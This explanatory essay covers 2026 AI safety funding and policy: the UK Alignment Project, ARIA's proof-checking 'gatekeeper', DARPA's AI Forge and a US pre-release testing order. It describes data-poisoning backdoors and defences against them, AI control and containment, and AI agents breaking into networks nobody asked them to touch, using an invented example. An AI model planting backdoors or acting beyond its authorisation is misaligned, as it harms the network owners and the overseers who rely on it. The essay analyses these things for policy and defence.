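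The British fund was large by the standards of AI safety funding when it began. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is a fairer comparison than the one the journalist Quinn made when OpenAI joined. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn called £27 million "a rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development, and asked how seriously the companies and the government were taking the effort.

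AISI's alignment team shrank in June 2026, when Irving and several colleagues left to found Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of learning. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley, California. A month later Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised it $160 million. Coefficient's chief executive called this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026).

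| Funding | Amount | Roughly, in pounds | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical alignment and oversight, 2024 | $12 million | £9 million | Various projects |
| Alignment Project at launch | £15 million | £15 million | To be chosen |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | £27 million | £27 million | About 60 projects |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | £59 million | Various projects |
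| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | £120 million | One organisation |

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution's founders believe that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that research at academic speed will be too slow. They want theorists and engineers to work together and AI systems to do much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power. If they are right about the timing, 60 separate grants averaging £450,000 are a poor fit for the problem, whatever the merits of each project.

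The best reply is that a research fund should be judged by what another pound would achieve, and theoretical work costs little besides salaries. The fund's figures suggest that more money would have helped, up to a point. It turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million to fund at the average grant, though some presumably deserved rejection. Resolution says that the field lacks experienced researchers to lead new teams, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

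Private money on this scale also weakens the case for public money, since philanthropists can pay for work that firms neglect. But Resolution depends for now on a single donor. It plans to pursue many lines of research in parallel, all inside one organisation that concentrates on theory and automation, while the British fund supports about 60 separate projects. The move to Berkeley also has a drawback for Britain. Resolution intends to publish most of its work, so British scientists will be able to read the results, but ministers also need experts nearby to explain them.

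### Developers as funders

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all build or sell AI systems, and all support a fund for research into whether such systems can be trusted. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Among the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. A developer could benefit without suppressing any findings, by favouring projects that improve its products over projects that might embarrass it and letting taxpayers share the cost.

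OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This is believable because OpenAI announced its grant months after the application deadline. But Anthropic and AWS joined at the start, and the fund's guidance allowed every funder to review and score applications "according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. This gave them a chance to influence the selection, though there is no evidence that either misused it.

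The work on midtraining supports the case for the fund because it found serious weaknesses in a method that matters to developers. OpenAI also argues that outside researchers should pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans, in case today's main methods stop working. Irving and the other founders of Resolution decided against joining an AI company because they wanted to be free to warn others if they found that alignment was harder than expected, and because they thought safety research inside the companies had converged on too few approaches.

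If the Alignment Project refused the companies' money, taxpayers and charities would have to pay more or fund fewer projects, even though developers profit from the systems that create the risk. A compulsory levy on all large developers would maintain their funding and stop any of them from free-riding on the rest. The state could then choose the projects without giving the companies a vote.

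## Safeguarded AI and the promise of mathematical guarantees

Most research the Alignment Project funds tries to measure or change how a model behaves. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to make safety depend less on the model's own behaviour. An AI system would act only after a computer had checked a mathematical proof that the action was acceptably safe. ARIA, which backs research it considers unlikely to happen otherwise, began the programme in mid-2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027.

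The case for Safeguarded AI was partly economic from the start. In an announcement by ARIA (2024), Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, said that people would get the benefits of AI only from "systems whose outputs can be verified and relied upon". This claim is narrower than the government's trust argument, and more convincing. An electricity company can't responsibly let a system run its network if nobody knows how often the system will fail. If someone could prove a limit on the failure rate, the company could weigh that risk against the savings.

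In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 restatement of the programme's aims, Ammann estimates the possible benefits in fields such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. ARIA uses that figure as a target when it chooses fields to work in. Ammann does not estimate how much of the benefit depends on having a proof.

### A checker between the AI and the grid

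Under the original method, experts write a mathematical model of the environment the AI will work in, including how likely different events are. They also write a specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe. The AI then proposes an action, along with a proof that the action meets the specification if the model is correct. A small, simple program checks the proof and blocks the action if any step fails. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

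Suppose a cable that supplies a town can carry 100 megawatts (MW). According to the model, the town's homes will use 80 MW on average over the next hour, and actual demand follows a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 5 MW. The specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of overloading the cable in any hour. An AI decides how much power to give to charging electric cars, which adds *x* MW to the load. The chance of an overload is then

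P(overload) = P(*Z* > (20 − *x*)/5)

where *Z* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The AI first proposes 8 MW. That leaves a margin of 12 MW, or 2.4 standard deviations, and about a 0.8% chance of an overload. No valid proof exists, so the checker blocks the plan. The AI then proposes 4 MW, which leaves a margin of 3.2 standard deviations and a 0.07% chance of an overload, and the checker lets the plan through. Anything up to about 4.5 MW would pass.

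The proof here is a line of arithmetic. For a real network, finding a proof could take an enormous search, but checking it would be much easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. The checker can therefore be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, states that "Speed from AI does not require trust in AI". If a proof passes the check, it doesn't matter how the AI found it or what the AI's aims are.

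A grid also changes from second to second, and a proof may have to cover every state it could reach. One tool for this is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller's actions always lower the number, the grid must settle, and nobody has to trace every possible path. Ammann hopes that AI can find such functions for systems too complicated for people, while a small checker confirms that they work.

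### When the model of the world is wrong

The main objection is that a proof holds only for the model and specification it assumes, and neither fully captures the real world. Suppose a cold winter makes the town's demand more erratic, so that the true standard deviation is 8 MW. Every step in the proof for the 4 MW plan is still correct, but an overload is now about 33 times as likely.

| Power for cars | Chance of overload if the model is right | Chance if demand is more erratic | Does the checker allow it? |
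|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0.003% | 0.6% | Yes |
| 4 MW | 0.07% | 2.3% | Yes |
| 8 MW | 0.8% | 6.7% | No |

If the AI charged cars at 4 MW all year, the cable would be overloaded for about 200 hours instead of six.

The specification can be wrong too. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, uses the example of traffic lights that must never show more than one green at a time. Lights that always stay red satisfy that rule. Similarly, an AI that never charges any cars keeps the load under 100 MW. The designers can add a rule that every car must be ready by morning, but only if they realise it is needed.

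ARIA accepts the objection and says in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail once a system is in use. One remedy is for the modellers to state a range instead of a single number. If the proof must hold for every standard deviation up to 6 MW, the most the AI can give the cars falls from 4.5 MW to about 1.5 MW. If the range goes up to 8 MW, the checker can't approve any charging, because the homes alone would break the limit. A more cautious model therefore reduces the economic benefit that justified the system.

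Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions, and a backup controller that can take over. In the example, the backup would stop charging cars once demand became too erratic. This is an easy case because a car can wait an hour, but a system with no safe way to pause would get less protection.

Engineers who don't use proofs also rely on assumptions, often unwritten ones. Ammann expects people to concentrate on auditing the specification and the assumptions while machines check the rest. This is an advantage, but a regulator would still have to find out whether the model matched the grid, which takes ordinary measurement and testing. Engineers know the physics of cables and transformers well but know much less about how people will behave, so a guarantee for a system that deals with the public would be weaker.

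### ARIA changes direction

ARIA first divided the programme into tools for writing models and checking proofs, AI trained to use those tools, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that, as of April 2025, nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings.

By November ARIA had cancelled the AI training work. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. He now thought that most of the necessary abilities would arrive without ARIA's help, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools. Taxpayers are better off when public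 funders cancel a competition because companies look likely to do the work anyway, but few funders do this just before the deadline.

ARIA then weakened the economic case by dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as power grids, and turning to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper makes the world safer only if the people who have dangerous models use it, and anyone can run a downloaded model without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

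The first-round projects continued. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The team is now working with companies to test AI tools. Ammann still lists the electricity grid among possible applications. The most interesting part of the economic argument was that an operator would accept AI with a proof where it would refuse AI without one. Nobody has yet tested this, and without the second round, ARIA has much less chance of showing it by the end of 2027.

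The case for the programme now rests more on security. AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in software, and an attacker may need only one that the defenders have missed. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once had their own wires but now run over the internet.

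The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving it secure, and an independent group of attackers then has a week to break it. The last week is for working out what went wrong and choosing the next target. The cycle includes attackers because a proof can't show that its specification left something out.

ARIA estimates that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year to the world. It bases this on estimates that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year and that 30% to 40% of this comes from attacks on the software itself, rather than from tricking staff or tampering with suppliers. ARIA's figure is a poor guide to what eight projects might achieve, because it depends on proofs protecting nearly all the software that matters.

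### The falling cost of proofs

Labour used to be the main obstacle to verifying software. Researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, or around one and a half lines per person per working day. But the results could be impressive. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes how expert attackers could not break the verified flight-control software that DARPA, the American defence research agency, built for a piloted helicopter.

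In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring such proofs into ordinary software engineering. Less than a year later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this had happened.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration. In a few weeks of work with the start-up Theorem, Anthropic had its Claude models prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, into statements that Claude could try to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million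 digits, so testing could never cover them all.

The proofs are extremely long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A small program at the core of a tool called Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

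The proofs show only that each test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that returned a wrong answer without failing one of those checks would still pass. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V chip, a much less common design than the x86 chips in most servers and desktop computers. Anthropic published specifications for some programs that it could not prove, so the 123 libraries are only the successes. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof that covers the entire run of a program on an x86 chip.

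Recent work in mathematics also suggests that AI is lowering the cost of computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, a goal mathematicians had been working towards for years. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to make a 166-page OpenAI proof checkable by computer. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook calls this a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude, but the comparison is between hours of human work and elapsed time, during which OpenAI may have used a great deal of computing power. The saving in money is probably smaller, though still very large.

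When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the harder part to get. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has already moved to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. AI companies may prove a lot of software secure on their own initiative, so ARIA can more easily justify spending public money on free tools that help people write and audit specifications, or on protecting a water company's old equipment, which AI developers have little reason to do.

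### Why code is easier than a model

Software consists of parts with definite meanings. Researchers can describe the effect of each machine instruction mathematically, although they sometimes have to resolve ambiguities in the chip's manual first. The claim "this program never reads memory outside its own space" is equally definite. Researchers can prove such a claim for one piece of a program at a time and then combine the results.

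A neural network is also only arithmetic, so in principle mathematicians can prove theorems about it. In practice, a large one has billions of interacting numbers and few clean divisions for splitting a proof into parts. Ammann acknowledges that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid will keep it stable, even though that network has a fairly clear job. For a chatbot, faster proof-writing doesn't help when there is no precise statement to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of honesty or of what the chatbot's designers intended. A memory error can be defined the same way for any program, but whether an answer misleads someone depends on the facts and on what the reader already believes.

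Proofs can still limit what an unpredictable model can do, which brings Safeguarded AI closer to control than to alignment. For example, verified software could enforce the cap on the hospital agent's payments even if the agent tried to get around it. The software could not ensure that the agent paid only genuine invoices, because whether an invoice is genuine depends on events outside the computer.

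Even this protection depends partly on the AI that helps build it. A sound checker will reject a false proof from an untrustworthy model, but the same model could help write a specification that omits an important case. Ammann lists how reliable and steerable AI systems will remain up to 2030 among the programme's open questions.

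## The US AI Action Plan and AI Forge

On 23 July 2025, a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project, President Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan. Most of the plan is about removing regulation and building up the American AI industry, but a short passage on research explains why the administration wants more predictable AI (archived in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The administration wrote that experts know roughly how language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake".

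### A tool the state can't rely on

The British and American governments started from the same fact but worried about different dangers. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, warned of systems that escape human control. The American passage is about armed forces that have powerful AI but can't depend on it. An air force might have a model that sorts drone footage faster than any team of analysts, but nobody can say when it will mistake a school bus for a missile launcher. The commander then has to either leave the model switched off or risk that mistake.

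This version of the security argument depends on the premise that going without AI is also dangerous. Otherwise, the state could avoid the risk of an unreliable tool by not using it, and the research wouldn't be worth funding. The administration thought going without AI was dangerous because rivals might adopt it sooner. In the same plan, it told defence and intelligence officials to keep comparing how far the US, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI for national security. The British argument doesn't depend on this premise, since a misaligned system built abroad could harm Britain even if no ministry ever bought one.

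The administration also made a version of the trust argument. In AGORA's copy of the plan, it listed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards among the reasons healthcare and other critical sectors were slow to adopt AI. It proposed national standards, a "try-first" culture across industry, and regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try out AI tools with a regulator's cooperation. It did not suggest that interpretability research would persuade hesitant hospitals to adopt AI.

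The administration put DARPA, the defence research agency, in charge of a new programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA had already worked on part of this problem through its Explainable AI programme, which paid researchers from 2017 to 2021 to build systems that could explain their decisions to users. Most of that work came before large language models were widely used, and these models are much harder to explain.

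### What AI Forge pays for

DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026, where it asked eight leading frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies what was missing. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five in each of the three areas, which DARPA's *AI Forge* lists for applicants. DARPA plans to update the list every six months because the field moves quickly.

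DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, announced the programme on 1 June 2026. Their partner was US CAISI, which the administration has since renamed. In the press release, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), they promised progress towards AI that is "significantly more reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings".

Universities lead all the projects. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, describes awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards a year. It allowed one response per university and received nearly 130, according to its programme page.

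Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the forum through which universities apply. GovSignals, which operates the forum's online platform, describes the procedure in *About AI Forge*. In each cycle, a university may submit one proposal of up to five pages on one challenge. A governing council invites the most promising teams to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. The first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million per project, excluding cloud computing costs.

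If DARPA funded five projects a year at that cap, it would spend $7.5 million (roughly £5.6 million) a year. The British fund has £27 million for about 60 projects, so AI Forge may be the smaller programme even though its individual grants are larger.

Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, but the teams should release their results under licences that let anyone reuse them. This is an odd combination for a programme meant to support "American AI dominance", because foreign armed forces will be able to use the results too. DARPA may consider this acceptable because American companies are more likely to adopt a method they can use freely, and the agency wants its methods in the models it will later buy.

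In late August 2026, the forum had 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first cycle has closed. GovSignals has posted a revised list of challenges for the second cycle. The list adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which includes ways to verify scientific results from AI systems that know more than any human expert.

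### Finding the cause of a decision

The first interpretability challenge is to find out what causes a model's decisions. Many existing methods show only that some feature of the input or the model's internal activity was correlated with the decision. Suppose a model labels a photograph as a tank, and an analyst finds strong internal signals for caterpillar tracks and for snow. Either could have caused the label. If most of the tanks in the training photographs stood in snow, the model may have learned to rely on snow.

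To find out, the analyst can switch off one signal at a time and run the model again. If the label stays without the signal for tracks but disappears without the signal for snow, then snow caused the decision. The analyst can then predict, before anyone deploys the model in a desert, that it will miss tanks there.

This works in small demonstrations, but DARPA wants methods that operators can use on large models in real missions, and that show how a model's internal mechanisms will behave under stress and how they change during operation. A large model may also have several mechanisms that can each produce the same answer, so an analyst who switches one off and sees no change could wrongly conclude that it played no part.

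### Tracing a failure after many steps

Another challenge is agents that fail only after a long series of actions. For example, an army's supply agent might take 40 steps to order spare parts, misread "boxes of 12" as single items at step 3, and order 12 times too many at step 40. An investigator who looked only at the last step would find a correctly completed order form.

DARPA asks for methods that can find the cause without access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models usually don't have. One approach is to save a record of each step and rerun the task with a single change. The investigator might run the task from step 3 100 times with the misreading left in and 100 times with it corrected. If the agent orders too many parts in 90 of the first set and 4 of the second, the misreading very probably caused the error.

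Finding the cause takes many more runs if two small errors together caused the failure. Forty steps contain 780 possible pairs, and testing each pair 200 times would take 156,000 runs, so researchers need a way to narrow the list to likely pairs before testing. DARPA also wants monitoring tools that keep a verifiable record of what the system did, so that an agency can work out who was responsible.

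### Living with poisoned data

The first robustness challenge assumes that an enemy has already tampered with the training data. Developers train large models on text from all over the internet, and nobody can check it all. DARPA warns that the same small number of manipulated files can be enough to plant a backdoor no matter how much data the developer uses.

Suppose 250 bad files are enough. If they are scattered among a million documents, an inspector has to read a random sample of about 12,000 for a 95% chance of coming across at least one. Among a billion documents, the sample has to be about 12 million. The inspector also has to recognise the bad file, and a competent attacker will have made it look ordinary.

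DARPA therefore wants training methods that limit the damage. One existing idea is to divide the data into, say, 101 parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Each file is in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If the models vote 80 to 21 that a vehicle is friendly, an attacker needs at least 30 poisoned files to reverse the result, however cleverly the attacker writes them. But each model learns from only about 1% of the data, so it will be much weaker than a model trained on everything, and the user has to run all 101. The challenge is getting a comparable guarantee for a single large model at a reasonable cost.

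DARPA's remaining area is "AI control", a term it uses more broadly than AISI does. For DARPA, the term covers both building systems that carry out people's intentions and containing systems that do not.

### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies the public spending by saying that companies underfund its challenges because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". It gives no figures for what companies spend, and several of the challenges look commercially valuable. Any developer that trains on web data has reason to fear data poisoning, and firms that let agents handle orders or databases would like to know why an agent went wrong partway through a task.

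DARPA expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry as well as by federal agencies. If it does, some businesses will profit from the research. Erwin Gianchandani, NSF's assistant director for technology, predicted that the programme would advance "AI capabilities", which companies have good reason to pay for.

The two claims are compatible if the benefit is real but slow to arrive, or if no single company can keep it for itself. DARPA calls the research "pre-competitive", meaning that rivals share the results before they compete on products. A better defence against poisoning would then be a public good, which justifies AI Forge more convincingly than the claim that the problems have little commercial use.

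The claim of neglect is most plausible where a developer's interests differ from its customers'. A developer can look inside its own model, so it has less need for tools that trace failures from the outside. Such tools would mostly help customers prove that the developer was at fault. Similarly, officials who certify military equipment need evidence in a form they can accept, and a company that sells mainly to offices has little reason to produce it.

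The eight companies at the workshop were well placed to know which problems they were neglecting, but they also stood to gain if the government paid for work they wanted done. DARPA tells companies on its programme page that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI, and companies that help design the tests for their own products may favour tests those products can pass.

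### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, objected to this kind of influence in April 2025, before the Action Plan appeared. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use talk of a race with China to avoid safety limits that engineers have applied since the early nuclear age. They think this will make the US less secure.

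Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop one of the first atomic bombs and later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. During the US arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in daily life. He believed that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate the risks and society's representatives should decide which ones are acceptable.

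Engineers turn such decisions into limits for particular systems. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which specify how often a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail when needed. The last column below uses the 3/*n* rule for rare failures, at 95% confidence.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure each time | Tests to pass in a row to confirm the upper limit |
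|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

An AI agent that does its job correctly 95% of the time would reach only the lowest level as a safety function, though that reliability would be impressive in many offices.

Khlaaf and West say that nobody has set limits like these for AI through a democratic process, so companies have substituted their own standards while keeping the traditional vocabulary. In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific environment. AI companies have used the term for claims about general-purpose models, for example that a model will not try to undermine its safeguards, without stating what chance of failure they would accept. Aviation regulators, by contrast,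 certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions and have no certificate for vehicles in general.

An official who sees the familiar term may then approve a system that has never met the standard the term normally refers to. According to Khlaaf and West, such systems give adversaries new ways to attack, and mistakes by the systems can kill soldiers and civilians. They cite a warning by the US Navy's chief information officer that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities". They also point to the Israeli military's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages in Gaza, even though such models are known to perform poorly in Arabic. A country that lowers its standards to get ahead of its rivals could weaken its own armed forces.

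This criticism closely fits one of AI Forge's robustness challenges, continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. An air defence system could learn to recognise a new type of drone within hours, but an enemy could send it a series of harmless flights until it learned to ignore that type. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and asks researchers to solve the security problems. It doesn't say for which missions this is true or how often the system may fail. By Starr's standard, technical experts have made a decision that wasn't theirs to make, and they made it before doing the research that would show how large the risk is.

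In the programme's defence, the administration accepted in the Action Plan that unpredictable AI is hard to use where lives are at stake, and funded research in response. Another AI Forge challenge is to develop robustness tests credible enough to support certification, using ideas from cybersecurity such as repeatability. Khlaaf and West want the armed forces to keep their existing standards for testing equipment, but officials can't apply those standards to a language model until someone invents tests that predict how it will behave in the field. If the research doesn't produce such tests, officials will have better grounds for refusing to use AI.

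Khlaaf and West also overstated the technical case. They wrote that the networks behind today's models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, but AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Their argument about thresholds still holds, because a system can prove new theorems and yet fail too often to run an emergency shutdown.

The defence justifies the research but not deploying AI before the results are in, and AI Forge does not require commanders to wait for them. The sponsors could answer much of the criticism by publishing, before the projects finish, the failure rate they would accept for each kind of mission.

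Some people who care about alignment welcome the military connection. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a website popular with alignment researchers, called the programme a crucial step towards using alignment research in government and military systems. Khlaaf and West think alignment research addresses the wrong question for these systems, because it deals with what a system is trying to do, while safety engineering deals with the harm it might cause while doing it. A targeting system could pursue exactly the goal its operators gave it and still hit the wrong building because its map was out of date, so armed forces would need both alignment research and safety engineering.

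### Cutting science while buying research

AI Forge depends on universities at a time when the administration is reducing their federal support. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told members of Congress at a July 2026 hearing that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027. NSF, NASA and other agencies would meanwhile provide $5 billion for AI in science. That money is for using AI to do research, not for making AI predictable.

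Committee members also asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up. That would pay for more than 600 AI Forge projects at the first cycle's per-project cap. Kratsios did not know the details but said NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded.

The cuts matter to AI Forge because its awards last only a year, which is long enough for an established team to try an idea but much too short to train a doctoral student. Universities have relied on longer grants, many from NSF, to build such teams. The government could therefore have money for interpretability projects but fewer people able to carry them out.

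According to Kovac, the administration has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research gets federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected, including several Nobel laureates. Kratsios replied that too few proposals now aim at groundbreaking ideas and that NSF would still choose on merit. The change would be especially risky for research on predictability, because a good project may show that a system the government is eager to use isn't ready.

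The government also needs its own experts. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published by Federal News Network in October, called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. US CAISI, one of the three agencies behind AI Forge, has a small budget, which limits how many specialists it can hire. Without enough specialists, an agency may struggle to tell a correct explanation of a model's behaviour from one that merely sounds convincing, a danger that DARPA raises about automated explanations. DARPA hopes AI Forge will encourage people to move between universities, companies and government, but they will move into government only if it has jobs for them.

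## The US testing order and the AI incidents of 2026

On 2 June 2026, the day after DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most capable AI models before their release. AI Forge pays for research that may take years to reach a product, whereas the order dealt with models that companies were about to sell. It focused mainly on the misuse of AI, particularly by hackers. But the most alarming incidents of the following months involved AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do.

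### A classified test and a 30-day look

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. The director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The qualifying score is also classified. NIST, the parent of US CAISI, has only a consulting role.

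A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. No developer has to take part, and Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft went further, proposing 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he explained, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs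 Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This suits misuse by people better than misbehaviour by the AI itself, since a prosecutor would normally look for a person who meant to break in. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless advised companies to check whether a court might treat their own agents' actions as unauthorised access.

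### What a test of ability can't show

In a typical cyber test, evaluators tell a model to break into a practice network and count how often it succeeds. This measures what the model can do when asked. Finding out whether it will break into a real network unasked requires a different test. Two invented models show how far the results of the two tests could differ if the NSA covered every model that solved at least 80% of its tasks.

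| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved when told to try | 90% | 60% |
| Covered by the order? | Yes | No |
| Ordinary jobs in which it breaks in unasked | None | 1 in 500 |
| Unrequested break-ins in a million jobs | 0 | 2,000 |

The NSA would examine the well-behaved model and wave the other one through.

Ability is still worth measuring, and it is the right measure for misuse, because a criminal already has the intention and needs only the skill from the model. Ability also limits misbehaviour, since a model that can't break into a network won't do so even if it tries. But that limit is less informative once most frontier models can break into well-defended systems, and the important differences between them are then in how they behave.

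Testing behaviour in the time available would be hard. If each trial takes an agent a full day and officials run 100 at once, they get 3,000 results in 30 days. Even if there were no failures, the 3/*n* rule would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 3,000 with 90 days of testing. Neither limit is low enough to be reassuring for a model that will do millions of jobs.

### Rules that only the participants can read

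The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with developers three days later, but refused to publish it. Some of the contents leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must restrict its employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

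The framework leaves out open models. This is strange for a scheme that tests models before release, because nobody can recall an open model once it is out, and the best ones are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to hand them to an American spy agency, but that doesn't explain why an American company's open model should be exempt.

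Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, called the secrecy "baffling" and said that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot regulate such an important technology (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller developers had a more practical complaint, because much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were (Fortune, 2026). A company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has an advantage over them, so the choice of partners matters commercially as well as for security. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that the government's allies would have to guess how it meant to carry out the policy.

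There is a good argument for keeping the test secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous skills might help attackers. But Trump classified only the test and the threshold. Asked about the rest, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). That answer gives no reason for withholding the rules. The White House could publish its definitions, its procedure and the number of models it has examined without revealing the test.

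Ropes & Gray point out that the classified criteria will also skip the public consultation that federal standards usually go through. If the NSA has set the threshold too high, outside experts won't be able to tell. Secrecy also makes the tests useless for building trust, because a hospital can't be reassured by a result it never sees. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still asking for it in October.

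### The break-in at Hugging Face

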